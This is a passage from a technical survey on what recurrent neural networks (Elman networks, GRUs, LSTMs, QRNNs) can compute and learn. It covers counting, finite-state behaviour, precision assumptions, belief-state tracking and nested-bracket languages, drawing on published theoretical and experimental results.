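The rest of the network receives the cell's value through tanh, which is 0 at 0, 0.76 at 1, and 0.9999 at 5. Zero and one are therefore easy to distinguish, but 5 and 6 hardly differ. That suits a counter machine, which only checks whether a counter is zero, but comparing two large counters is unreliable unless the designer removes the tanh.

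A GRU uses a single gate $g_t$ to divide the weight between the old value and the candidate, so it cannot keep all of the old value and also add to it. Weiss and colleagues point out that LSTM variants that tie their two gates together in this way also cannot count in a single cell.

A GRU can still count for a while with intermediate gate values. For instance, with $g_t = 1/2$ and a candidate of 0, it halves a unit at each symbol, so the unit's value records how many symbols it has read. In 32-bit arithmetic, the value rounds to 0 after about 150 halvings and the count is lost. The unit also cannot double its value, so counting down requires a second unit. This method requires the gate to stay at exactly 1/2, whereas an LSTM's gates only need to be close to their extremes.

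Elman networks with tanh have a similar problem, because the count has to fit between −1 and 1. ReLU has no upper limit, and Weiss and colleagues describe a counter made of two units, one that counts additions and another that counts subtractions. The counter is at zero when the two are equal. Elman networks with ReLU are hard to train because their values can grow without limit, which can make the training signal explode.

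The LSTM construction covers only what Weiss and colleagues call simplified counter machines, in which the current symbol alone determines how each counter changes. Merrill proved in 2020 that these are strictly weaker than ordinary counter machines. For example, they cannot recognise strings of $m$ a's followed by $2m$ b's. Each symbol always changes a counter in the same way, by at most 1, so a counter can test whether the numbers of a's and b's are equal but not whether there are twice as many b's. An LSTM avoids this limit because its gates also depend on its previous output. One cell can track whether the number of b's so far is odd or even, so that another subtracts 1 only at every second b.

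### Networks that react to their own count

The quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN) differs from the LSTM because it lacks this feedback from output to gates. James Bradbury and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a faster hybrid of recurrent and convolutional networks. It has the same kind of cell as the LSTM but computes its gates from only the last few input symbols. A QRNN can count, and a later layer can use the count, but the count cannot affect the cell's updates.

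Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) make the difference precise in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* by comparing networks with weighted finite-state machines. Each transition in such a machine has a number. The machine may follow several paths for the same string; it multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the products. Merrill and colleagues call a type of network rationally recurrent if such machines can compute everything its state can represent.

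A saturated QRNN is rationally recurrent, but a saturated LSTM is not. The proof uses the function "number of a's minus number of b's, but never less than 0". An LSTM can compute it on strings of a's followed by b's, by closing the input gate when a b arrives and the cell is already at 0. Now write the function as a table, with $i$ a's in row $i$ and $j$ b's in column $j$, both starting from 0:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & \cdots \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & \cdots \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & \cdots \\ 3 & 2 & 1 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

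After reading the a's, a weighted machine with $s$ states has only $s$ numbers, and its final result is a weighted sum of them. Its table therefore has rank at most $s$, meaning that at most $s$ rows are linearly independent. But in this table each row after the first has a non-zero entry in a column where all earlier rows have 0, so the rank grows without limit and no finite number of states is enough.

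There is a consequence for languages as well. Take the strings that begin with $a^n b^n$, for some $n$ above zero, and continue in any way at all. An LSTM can notice when its count returns to zero and remember this. To see why a one-layer QRNN fails, suppose it looks at the last three symbols, and compare these two strings:

- 10 a's, 10 b's, 10 a's, 10 b's, 10 a's, 10 b's
- 10 a's, 9 b's, 10 a's, 11 b's, 10 a's, 10 b's

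Only the first string is in the language. Both contain the same three-symbol windows, equally often, in a slightly different order. The order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect a total, so the counts come out the same. Resets don't help, because any kind of window that causes a reset occurs again in the long ending the strings share. The QRNN therefore finishes in the same state on both, and no later processing of that state can tell them apart. Merrill and colleagues show that a second QRNN layer solves the problem (provided the language also includes the empty string), because it receives the first layer's output at every step. In their training experiments, one-layer QRNNs did worse than LSTMs on this language.

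The resulting hierarchy has two dimensions:

| Bits of memory after $n$ symbols | Rationally recurrent | Not rationally recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Elman network, GRU | None |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | QRNN | LSTM |
| Proportional to $n$ | Weighted finite-state machine | Network with a stack |

A weighted machine can convert a binary string to its numerical value, such as 101 to 5, so being rationally recurrent is not in itself a weakness. None of the ordinary recurrent networks in the table can do this conversion, with or without saturation, because the value grows exponentially with the string's length, while an LSTM cell grows by at most 1 per step.

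### From accepting strings to assigning probabilities

Assigning probabilities to strings, as a language model does, is more demanding than accepting or rejecting them. Svete and Cotterell proved that Elman networks with hard-threshold units can represent exactly the same probability distributions as deterministic probabilistic finite-state machines. In such a machine, the current state and symbol determine the next state, and each state has its own probabilities for what comes next. To build the machine into a network, they start from the units for state-and-symbol pairs. Only one of these units is on at a time, so its output weights can be the logarithms of the probabilities for its state.

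Requiring a machine to be deterministic excludes some finite-state distributions. Suppose a machine reads an a and moves to one of two states with equal probability. At each step, the first state produces b with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the string with c. The second produces b with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the string with c. An observer who has seen only the a gives c a probability of 0.5. This falls to 0.18 after one b, about 0.110 after two, and about 0.101 after three, because each b makes it more likely that the machine is in the first state. The probability approaches 0.1 but is different after every b, so a deterministic machine would need infinitely many states to match it exactly. In practice, half a dozen states would give a very close approximation.

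A network that must also reproduce a machine's probabilities can need more units. Indyk's method of compressing a machine to about $\sqrt{|Q|}$ units per symbol no longer works in general. Svete and Cotterell show that some machines need a number of units proportional to the number of states, because the states can have unrelated probabilities and the network has to produce all of them from one shared output matrix. Machines whose probabilities follow a pattern may need far fewer units.

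### What "finite precision" means in each result

Weiss and colleagues state that ReLU networks with finite precision are more powerful than finite-state machines, while Korsky and Berwick proved a year later that the two are equally powerful. Both groups consider networks that take one step per symbol, and both are right because they mean different things by "finite precision".

Korsky and Berwick give each of $m$ units a fixed number of bits, $k$. The hidden state then has $2^{mk}$ possible values, so the network is a finite-state machine in the same sense as the laptop mentioned earlier. The argument doesn't depend on ReLU, so it also applies to LSTMs, and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) states it for recurrent networks in general.

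Weiss and colleagues rule out arbitrarily fine fractions but let whole numbers grow. A counter that has reached $n$ needs about $\log_2 n$ bits. That is only 20 bits after a million symbols, but the number of bits has no upper limit. Merrill makes this explicit by allowing $O(\log n)$ bits for each value on strings of length $n$. The LSTM's advantage over a finite-state machine depends entirely on letting the number of bits grow.

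On a computer, the growth does stop. The standard 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, but adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used to train large models, the same thing happens at 256. An LSTM in 32-bit arithmetic is therefore a finite-state machine that can behave exactly like a counter machine on any string of up to 16 million symbols.

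Counting the states that fit into a fixed number of bits doesn't distinguish the architectures either. An Elman network with ten 32-bit units has up to $2^{320}$ states, far more than a saturated ten-cell LSTM could reach on any realistic input. But nearly all of those states are fine gradations between −1 and 1, which disappear in saturation and can be scrambled by a little noise, whereas the LSTM's counts are whole numbers, a full unit apart.

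Korsky and Berwick also show that with unlimited precision, a ReLU network can implement a stack even if it takes only one step per symbol. Their network has six units and can match nested brackets of any number of types. Like Siegelmann and Sontag, they store the stack in the digits of a fraction. An opening bracket has to divide the fraction and a closing bracket has to multiply it. A single unit with fixed weights cannot do both, so they use one unit for each operation. The current symbol makes the input to the unit for the wrong operation negative, and ReLU sets that unit to 0. The other four units detect and record mistakes.

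The main results make these assumptions. All except the first concern networks that take one step per symbol.

| Result | Assumption about numbers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Exact fractions, and unlimited steps after the input | A network can simulate any Turing machine |
| Korsky and Berwick, on brackets | Exact fractions | A ReLU network can have a stack |
| Weiss and colleagues | No fine fractions, but whole numbers can grow | LSTMs and ReLU networks can count; GRUs and tanh networks cannot |
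| Merrill | Saturation, with $O(\log n)$ bits per value | Elman networks and GRUs are finite-state; LSTMs have $O(n^k)$ states |
| Omlin and Giles | Real-valued sigmoid units with large finite weights | A network can follow any finite-state machine on strings of any length |
| Svete and Cotterell | Units that output only 0 or 1 | Elman networks match deterministic probabilistic finite-state machines |
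| Korsky and Berwick, on finite precision | A fixed number of bits per unit | ReLU networks and GRUs are equivalent to finite-state machines |

In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) argue that a theorem about what a limited-precision network can compute must specify how the arithmetic rounds and what happens when a number becomes too large, as well as the number of bits. Several well-known results, including those of Weiss and colleagues and of Omlin and Giles, leave these details unspecified. Nowak and colleagues show that, for one family of linear recurrent layers, whether the layer can count modulo an even number depends on whether it uses floating-point numbers or unsigned integers.

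In bfloat16, an LSTM-style counter for $a^n b^n$ cannot count past 256. After 300 a's, only 256 b's are needed to return it to zero, so the network wrongly accepts a string with 300 a's and 256 b's. An 8-bit unsigned integer counter that wraps around from 255 to 0 reaches 44 after 300 a's. The network then correctly accepts 300 b's but also wrongly accepts 44.

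## Do networks trained on finite-state tasks learn finite-state machines?

Networks trained on finite-state tasks often learn finite-state machines, but rarely the smallest one for the task. The result depends heavily on the training data and the initial weights. Researchers began to study the question experimentally in the late 1980s.

### Clusters of hidden states

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict each next letter in strings from a small finite-state grammar. Every letter occurs at two places in the grammar, with different successors, so the current letter alone isn't enough to predict the next. After training on 60,000 strings of at most 30 letters, the network classified 70,000 random strings as grammatical or ungrammatical without error. Its predictions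 were still correct on strings of more than 100 letters.

The researchers then grouped the network's hidden states by similarity. Each group corresponded to one node of the grammar, regardless of which letter the network had just read. But the states within a group were further divided by the path that had led to the node, whereas a finite-state machine doesn't record how it reached a state. The groups also matched the nodes this closely only when the network had few hidden units. Networks with more units than they needed could follow the grammar equally well without such a match.

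The trace of the path can be useful. In another experiment, no string could be longer than eight letters, so the legal continuations depended on the position in the string as well as the node. After TSSXXV, two different letters may follow, but after TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, only one may. A network with 15 hidden units learned such distinctions from 21 of the 43 legal strings. (The language is still regular, but its machine needs more states.)

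In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained several networks on a randomly generated ten-state language. The networks multiply state units by input units, and Omlin and Giles later proved their stability result for this type. Giles, Miller and colleagues then extracted a finite-state machine from the regions of hidden space that the networks used. The extracted machine was exactly right, but the trained networks typically misclassified under 1% of the 65,535 strings with up to 15 symbols, so they only approximated the machine.

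Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, found that networks of this type form clusters of hidden states, but that the clusters become unstable as test strings get longer. Small errors build up until a hidden state drifts out of its cluster, and training on short strings does little to prevent this. However, Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, reported solutions that were correct on strings of any length. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, wrote that Pollack had seen hidden states arranged in fractal patterns rather than a finite set of clusters, and that such networks can learn languages that no finite-state machine recognises.

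### From a tree to a finite-state machine

These experiments mostly examined networks after training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe followed the hidden states during training and proposed an explanation for how a finite-state machine develops. For their main task, parity, they trained an Elman-type network with 100 ReLU units on all of the about 2,000 strings of up to 10 symbols, and tested it on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

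At regular points in training, they counted the network's distinct states, treating two hidden states as the same if they were closer than 1% of the overall spread. The count was low at first because small initial weights put all hidden states close together. It then grew until the states formed a complete tree, in which every training string had its own state and the network had memorised the answers. States began to merge just as the training error reached zero. Giles and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in the number of states they extracted.

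Eventually, every transition from a remaining state led to another remaining state. The network was then a finite-state machine, which determined its behaviour on strings of every length. The error on long test strings, which had hardly changed until then, fell suddenly at all tested lengths at once.

The training objective doesn't reward merging hidden states, but Van Rossem and Saxe argue that merging follows from continuity. Suppose two strings need the same answer and have nearby hidden states, but the network answers only the first correctly. Moving the second state towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer. This is often the quickest way to reduce the error, so gradient descent pulls the two states together.

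To make this precise, they modelled a pair of nearby states as two points that training can move freely, and approximated the output after each continuation as a linear function of the state. In this model, the distance $d$ between the two states ends at

$$d^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}, \qquad A = d_0^2 - kNr$$

Here $B$ measures how much the required outputs differ over all the continuations in the training data, and $d_0$ is the initial distance. $N$ is the number of continuations, $r$ measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to a difference in the state, and $k$ is the learning speed of the hidden states relative to that of the outputs. If $B$ is above zero, the states cannot merge. If $B$ is zero and $A$ is positive, they move closer but stop at $d^2 = A$. They merge only if $B$ is zero and $A$ is negative.

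For a network with small initial weights, the second requirement becomes roughly

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

where $G$ is the factor, below 1, by which one update initially shrinks the distance between two states. $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, which is 0 here. As an example, let $G$ be 0.1 and compare pairs of equal-length strings in the parity data. Two strings of length 3 share 255 continuations, which makes the right-hand side 255,000. At length 6 they share only 31, but the right-hand side is 31 million. Longer strings should therefore merge more easily. Because $C$ is unknown, the formula predicts which changes help but not the point at which merging starts.

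In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of strings merged, and in every pair the two strings required the same output after every continuation. This agrees with the model, but it is also nearly unavoidable for parity, because a network that merged an odd string with an even one would give the wrong output for one of them, and this network had learned all its training strings.

The conditions under which merging happened are better evidence. Pairs merged only if the shorter string exceeded a certain length, as the formula predicts. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. Every network learned its training strings, but those with too little data or large initial weights kept their trees and did no better than chance on strings of length 100. With more data and smaller initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100%. So when two networks have the same design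 and perfect training scores on the same task, one can be a lookup tree and the other a finite-state machine.

The model does not explain why the tree appears first. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the state for a long string resulting from many applications of the update rule, so a change in the weights moves it further than the state for a short string. Two states that will eventually merge can therefore separate for a while because one moves faster. They observed this more often in pairs of strings whose lengths differed greatly. They also found that the average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers were not a side effect of all the states shrinking together.

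The trained network still had many more than two states. The training strings form about a million pairs with the same parity, so at most about a tenth of them merged. Some strings were too short to merge, and other pairs may never have come close enough during training to affect each other. The redundant states do no harm, because the network needs only enough mergers to stop new states from appearing. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced the network's machine to two states, Even and Odd.

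Parity is an unusually favourable task because a string's correct answer reveals which state the machine should be in. Van Rossem and Saxe also found similar results for parity with tanh in place of ReLU, and for randomly generated machines with up to seven states, where false mergers might be expected. In languages other than parity, two states can give the same answer now and different answers later, and the longest training strings, which merge most easily, have no continuations in the data that could reveal such a difference. Van Rossem and Saxe do not claim that the model covers all of training, since it leaves out noise, regularisation and any interaction among more than two states.

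### Fewer states than the task requires

Some networks have redundant states, but others seem to have fewer states than the minimal machine, the smallest one that recognises the language. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported such networks in *Representing Formal Languages*. They generated about 500 regular languages at random, some with minimal machines of up to 14 states, and trained a network on each using 1,000 strings, half of them in the language.

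They then ran the network and the minimal machine on the same strings, and trained a decoder to infer the machine's state from the network's hidden state. The decoder was not very accurate, and it got worse as the machines got larger. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the low accuracy was probably not because the network encoded the same states nonlinearly.

Decoding accuracy improved when Michalenko and colleagues let the decoder treat certain states as one. They tried every pair of states, merged the pair that improved accuracy most, and repeated this until two states were left. Any merger makes decoding easier, since a machine with one state is trivial to decode, so they used random mergers as a baseline. The chosen mergers improved accuracy considerably more than random ones, and a few were usually enough for high accuracy.

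The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simplified e-mail addresses, the first two states to merge both read a run of letters from a to d, but in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, the procedure tended to merge states that represented the same position in the string. The networks seemed to have learned states like "reading letters" or "at the third character" without fully separating the circumstances in which each could occur.

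But for any two states of a minimal machine, there is some continuation that the machine accepts from one and rejects from the other. A network that had completely lost the distinction between two states would therefore misclassify some strings. Either these networks did misclassify strings, or they kept the distinction in a form that the decoders missed. The first seems quite likely, because Michalenko and colleagues made their negative training examples by swapping or shuffling the characters of valid strings, and a network can probably reject most of these without tracking every state.

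This could also explain why their result looks like the opposite of van Rossem and Saxe's. A network trained on every short string must make all the distinctions those strings reveal, and can keep extra ones, while one trained on 1,000 examples from a larger language may never see the strings for which a particular distinction matters.

Some evidence comes from more practical tasks. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) trains recurrent networks on pairs of input and output strings and converts them into finite-state transducers, which are finite-state machines that also produce output. The paper takes the accuracy of these machines as support for the idea that the networks' hidden states are organised like the states of an automaton. It also notes that accurate machines have proved much harder to obtain from LSTMs and other gated networks, so the findings for Elman-type networks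 may not carry over to them.

### An exact machine in two units

Tests on long strings cannot rule out drift on even longer ones. For very small networks, though, researchers can prove that the states never drift apart. Anselmi (2026) proves this for binary addition in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*. The network reads two numbers from right to left, one pair of bits at a time, and outputs one bit of the sum at each step. A finite-state machine needs two states for this task, one for "carry" and one for "no carry".

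Anselmi trained Elman networks with two tanh units to add binary numbers. The usual classification loss keeps rewarding higher confidence after the answer is right, which Anselmi argues prevents the hidden states from settling. Anselmi instead used a loss that is zero while the network gives the correct bit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and that penalises anything outside that range. When networks were trained on all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers, the loss fluctuated for thousands of epochs, then dropped from 0.001 to exactly 0 between epochs 8,716 and 8,717. The drop was sudden partly because this loss becomes zero as soon as the last prediction enters the permitted range. Still, the trained networks made no errors on any sum of numbers up to 14 bits, or on long random sums. Training on sixteen sums was also enough, but it took about 300,000 epochs and a modified optimiser.

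Anselmi then adjusted some of the trained weights by hand to get simpler values. In one of the resulting networks, the two hidden units affect the next step only through a single number, $Z = -0.4h_1 - 0.25h_2$. If $s$ is the number of 1s in the current pair of bits, then

$$Z_t = -0.4\tanh(Z_{t-1} + 0.25s - 0.7) - 0.25\tanh(3.5 - 2.25s - 8.75Z_{t-1})$$

A value of $Z$ near 0 means "no carry", and a value around 0.25 means "carry":

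| $Z$ before | Bits to add | Output bit | $Z$ after | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.01 | No |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | −0.04 | No |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 0.27 | 0 and 0 | 1 | −0.04 | No |
| 0.27 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 0.27 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.22 | Yes |

The values vary slightly with the path, as they did within the clusters that Cleeremans and colleagues found, but here the variation cannot build up. If $Z$ starts in one of two ranges, −0.06 to 0.01 or 0.21 to 0.29, then after any input it lies strictly inside the correct one. By induction, the network adds numbers of any length without error. The gap between the ranges also leaves room for small rounding errors and weight changes. Anselmi proves that a region of weight settings around this one works, so training does not have to find exact weights, though it would for Siegelmann and Sontag's stack.

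The proof applies to the adjusted weights, while the evidence for the networks as trained still comes from tests. The special loss function is not always necessary, since van Rossem and Saxe trained their much larger parity networks with ordinary squared error.

### Tracking probabilities instead of states

In all these tasks, the string read so far determines the correct state. This is usually not true for a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among a finite set of states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its state. An observer sees only the symbols, so even one who knows the model perfectly can usually infer only how likely each state is.

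This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) notes that a belief state implies a probability for every possible future sequence, so an ideal predictor needs nothing else from the past. If the belief is a row vector $b$, then after the symbol $x$ it becomes

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a model in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

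For example, suppose that a source emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and switches states with probability 0.1 after each symbol. An observer with no initial information would reach these beliefs:

| Symbols seen | Probability of state A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
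| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The order of the symbols matters because recent symbols give more information about the current state. In a long run of 1s, the probability of state A rises towards 0.87 without reaching it. The best predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, as it does for the two-state random machine described earlier.

Does a trained network track these beliefs? *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) cites a theorem that a recurrent network can predict the next symbol as well as possible only if its hidden state contains everything in the past that bears on the entire future. Information that doesn't help predict the next symbol may matter ten symbols later, and only the hidden state can carry it forward. The theorem describes ideal predictors, but according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer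 representations* (2025), researchers have also found belief states in the activations of trained recurrent networks and transformers. The belief states are encoded linearly, so a fixed linear map can recover the probabilities from the activations.

A network of this kind fits neither description well. It has no stored items to look up, and two histories that lead to the same belief are interchangeable, as in a finite-state machine. But its states form a continuum, and nearby states lead to similar predictions. A transition table would leave out the similarity that makes the states easy to interpret.

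A network can use infinitely many values without depending on unlimited precision. In the example, each step shrinks any difference between two beliefs, measured in log odds, by at least a fifth, because the source may have switched states. Small errors therefore fade, whereas in the fractional stack each pop multiplied them by four. Rounding the probability to two decimal places would give a machine with about a hundred states that would probably predict almost as well.

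### States without fixed points

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained Elman-type ReLU networks to generate, rather than predict, sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. The networks received only fresh random noise at each step, with no symbols, so the results don't test whether networks track beliefs. They do show how a deterministic update can produce random jumps between states.

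Torre and colleagues found that, without noise, every trajectory of such a network ended at the same fixed point, meaning a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged and to which nearby states return. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed loop, always in the same direction, and more noise made the loop larger. The loop was absent early in training and appeared abruptly. This differs from the structure one might expect, in which the network has a fixed point for each state of the model and noise occasionally knocks it from one to another.

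In networks trained on a two-state model, the loop has two slow regions, each associated with a different output. The hidden state typically stays in one region for more than eight steps while noise moves it about. If it drifts to the edge, it enters a zone where small differences grow, then crosses to the other region in a step or two, almost regardless of further noise.

Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to two groups of three units. Each unit is off while the hidden state is inside a slow region. When the hidden state reaches the region's edge, the unit is close to its threshold, and a little more noise switches it on. The units in a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and pass it on to the groups of three. The hidden state stayed in its current region when the researchers silenced the small groups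 or cut off the noise to the larger ones. Doubling the activity of the small groups made the hidden state overshoot the other region.

The number of slow regions does not always match the number of states in the model. Torre and colleagues also used models with three, four and five states in a row, whose output probabilities changed gradually from one end to the other. The networks produced the intermediate probabilities through the way the output weights mapped positions along the loop to probabilities, without developing additional slow regions. For models whose states form a ring or are all connected to one another, the networks combined several loops, each linking a pair of slow regions. Counting fixed points would suggest that each of these networks has only one state.

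## Do recurrent networks learn to count and to track nested brackets?

Recurrent networks can learn to count, and to match nested brackets up to a limited depth, well enough to handle strings much longer than those in training. But their counts are usually slightly inexact, so they fail once the strings are long enough. Their test scores also depend on how closely the invalid strings in the test resemble the valid ones.

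### Counting a's and b's

To test their theory, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept strings of the form $a^n b^n$ and reject others. In training, $n$ went up to 100, and the wrong strings had unequal numbers of a's and b's. Both networks learned to classify a held-out set of examples perfectly, but they differed in closer tests:

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
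| Accepts strings with one b too many | when $n$ is above 256 | when $n$ is above 38 |
| Rejects correct strings | when $n$ is above 256 | when $n$ is above 198 |
| Accuracy on random strings with $n$ up to 200 and counts off by two at most | 100% | 87.0% |

The GRU therefore made mistakes well within its training range. For $a^n b^n c^n$, with $n$ up to 50 in training, the LSTM was correct up to $n = 100$, while the GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's.

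The LSTM's counting was visible in its cells. When Weiss and colleagues fed it 1,000 a's and then 1,000 b's, the value of its counting cell rose and then fell steadily, even though the network misclassified the string. The LSTM for $a^n b^n c^n$ used two counting cells. Some GRU units may have counted over a short range, but none did so clearly.

Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's eventual failure to gates that are not fully saturated. A cell might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. After $n$ of each, it holds $0.01n$ instead of 0, and once this remainder is large enough, the network accepts the string only with an extra b. That matches the errors beyond 256, where the LSTM rejected $a^n b^n$ but accepted the same string with one more b. The real imbalance must have been smaller than in this example. If a remainder of 0.5 causes an error, the example cell would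 fail at about $n = 50$, while a cell that lasts until 256 is off by only about 0.002 per pair.

A forget gate slightly below 1 can do more damage, because it shrinks the whole count at every step. Suppose the gate has the value $f$, and the cell adds $u$ for each a and subtracts $v$ for each b. After $n$ of each, the cell holds

$$\frac{1-f^n}{1-f}\,\left(u f^n - v\right)$$

With $f = 0.999$ and $u = v = 1$, the cell reaches about 95 after 100 a's and ends at about −9 after 100 b's. Training can compensate by making $v$ slightly smaller than $u$, but the cell then returns to exactly 0 only when $f^n = v/u$, which holds for a single value of $n$. A network can therefore look accurate at every length in its training data and still leak enough to miscount longer strings.

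### Counting by spiralling

Although the GRU failed in these experiments, Merrill found that Elman networks and GRUs, like LSTMs, could learn to count far beyond their training range. The networks had only two units and were trained to predict the next symbol in strings of the form $a^n b^n c$ with $n$ between 5 and 1,000. On strings with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200, all three architectures predicted at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly, including every final c.

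Merrill suggests that the training objective explains the difference from Weiss and colleagues' results. A network that predicts every next symbol gets feedback at every step, while one that accepts or rejects strings gets a single bit per string. Later evidence supports this only weakly. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained Elman networks and LSTMs to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, with and without next-symbol prediction as an additional objective. Adding it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Merrill's training strings were also ten times as long as Weiss and colleagues', which may matter as much. And Merrill's measure is less strict, since an accuracy of 99.9% on strings of about 4,200 symbols allows several mistakes per string.

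*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, gives an older explanation of how an Elman network can count even though its units stay within a fixed range. It reviews experiments that began in 1995, when Wiles and Elman trained networks with two hidden units to predict each next symbol in a stream of $a^n b^n$ strings, with $n$ from 1 to 11.

In a typical trained network, each a brings the hidden state closer to a fixed point at (0.44, 0.03). The state lands on alternate sides of this point, and each a multiplies its distance from the point by about 0.775, so the distance encodes the number of a's. The first b then moves the state close to a second fixed point, at (0.05, 0.41), which repels it. Each further b multiplies the distance from that point by about 1.36. Because 0.775 × 1.36 is close to 1, each b roughly undoes the effect of one a. The last b moves the state across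 a boundary, and the network then predicts an a, the start of the next string.

With factors of exactly 1/2 and 2, five a's would reduce a distance of 1 to 1/32, and five b's would return it to 1. Like Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, this method stores information in ever finer fractions, and it works for any $n$ if the numbers are exact.

Networks trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ extend the method, and only need another direction in the same hidden-state space to do so. While they read the b's, the hidden state moves away from a fixed point in one direction, which counts down the a's, and approaches it in another, which prepares the count for the c's. A symbolic machine that handles $a^n b^n$ with a stack would need something more powerful to handle $a^n b^n c^n$.

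This counting method is hard to learn, however. To count high, the network has to shrink and expand distances slowly, by factors close to 1. But 1 is the boundary between a fixed point that attracts and one that repels, so a small change in the weights can reverse the network's behaviour. Gradient descent repeatedly found a solution and then lost it. Many of the networks trained up to $n = 11$ generalised to 12 or 13, and one reached 18. A different training method, which kept new weights only if they improved the predictions, was more stable and produced a network that counted to 49.

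### What noise does to a learned count

In the second experiment, Merrill added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden state at every step or, for the LSTM, to its cell.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy on the final c with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 100.0% | 49.9% | 100.0% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 53.9% | 100.0% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

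The perfect scores on the final c are misleading. A network that predicts c after every b gets all the a's and the final c right but nearly all the b's wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%. The Elman network's result fits this pattern almost exactly, and the GRU's comes close.

The spacing between counts explains the difference. If a unit has to represent 2,200 different counts between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are on average less than 0.001 apart, which is far smaller than noise of 0.1. The LSTM's counts can be 1 apart. But an LSTM cell cannot remove noise once it has entered, so over the 4,200 steps of a test string, independent errors of 0.1 would add up to a typical error of about six counts. That would affect only around 0.15% of the symbols and would barely change the overall accuracy.

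The label "finite-state" therefore poorly describes Elman networks and GRUs without noise, which may count into the thousands. Wiles and colleagues compare such imperfect counting with people's grasp of grammar. Linguists usually say that people know rules for unlimited nesting, even though speakers make mistakes after a few levels. On this view, the network that counted to 49 had learned the rule for $a^n b^n$ and applied it imperfectly.

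One can also describe that network as a finite-state machine with about 100 states, but that description does not explain why the network can handle strings longer than any it has seen. At one point during training, the network jumped from $n = 42$ to $n = 49$. Matched rates of shrinking and expanding explain the jump, because a network with them does not need to learn each new value of $n$ separately.

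### One type of bracket, or several

Counting is enough to track nested brackets of one type. The network adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. A closing bracket is allowed whenever the count is above 0, and the string may end when it is 0. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues showed in 2019 that an LSTM with a single unit can learn the language with one type of bracket but fails with two, according to *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024).

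With two types of bracket, the network needs a stack. The 2020 paper by Hewitt and colleagues mentioned earlier proves that on the order of $m \log k$ units are enough for $k$ types of bracket and a depth of at most $m$. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, Hewitt's blog post about the proof, explains how to build such networks. A limit on depth is reasonable for human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep. Bracket languages are still a crude stand-in for human language, and *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) argues that they lack many of its properties.

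The LSTM version divides the cell vector into $m$ internal slots, with the oldest open bracket in slot 1. The output gate reveals only the most recent bracket. This is what the slots contain as the network reads a string with three types of bracket:

| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot that the output gate reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | empty | empty | 1 |
| [ | ( | [ | empty | 2 |
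| { | ( | [ | { | 3 |
| } | ( | [ | empty | 2 |
| ] | ( | empty | empty | 1 |

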